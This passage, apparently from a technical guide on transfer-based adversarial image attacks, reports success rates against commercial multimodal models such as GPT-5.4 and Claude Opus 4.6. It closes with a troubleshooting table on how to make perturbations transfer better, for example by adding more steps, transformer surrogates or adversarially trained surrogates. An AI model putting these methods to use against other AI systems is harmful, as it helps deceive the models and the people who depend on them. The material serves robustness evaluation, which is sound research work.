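Results with fewer surrogates fit this explanation. When Yuan and colleagues used one public encoder instead of three, their attack's success rate fell from 44.5% to 6% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. The single-encoder rates are whole numbers, probably because they come from a smaller sample. As with ordinary classifiers, most of a perturbation made with one encoder appears to be specific to that encoder.

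The type of surrogate probably matters too. Liu and colleagues tested adversarial examples made on ordinary ImageNet classifiers against three open multimodal models, which were clearly harder to fool than classifiers. A low success rate on a multimodal model may therefore mean only that the surrogates were trained on a different kind of data.

### From symptom to likely cause

The table lists common signs of failure in a transfer test, with the most likely cause of each and a way to check it.

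| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Success is near 100% on the surrogates and near zero elsewhere | The perturbation has overfitted to the surrogates | Add input transformations or tune the surrogate before calling the target robust |
| Success is low on the surrogate itself | The surrogate is too robust for the budget, the attack has too few steps, or its settings suit another task | Raise the number of steps, then check the step size and pixel scale |
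| One surrogate has a much lower success rate than the others | The fusion rule gives it too little influence | Record each surrogate's rate and try another rule |
| The attack fools convolutional targets but not transformers | No surrogate resembles a transformer | Add one |
| Untargeted success is high but targeted success is near zero | The perturbation removes evidence for the true class without adding features of the chosen class that other networks use | Use more steps, more varied surrogates or stronger transformations |
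| Weak and strong attacks score about the same on a defended target | The target's errors on clean images dominate the rate | Count only images that the target originally gets right |
| The attack fools ordinary targets but not adversarially trained ones | The surrogates rely on features that the defended target ignores | Add an adversarially trained surrogate |
| Success against a purifier is much higher than in other studies | The surrogate and target share a classifier | Repeat the test with a different classifier behind the purifier |
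| Two studies report very different rates for one commercial model | The attacks, chosen targets or definitions of success differ | Compare an attack that both studies ran |
| Even failed attacks score well above zero with a language model as judge | The judge gives credit by default | Run the judge on unmodified images |
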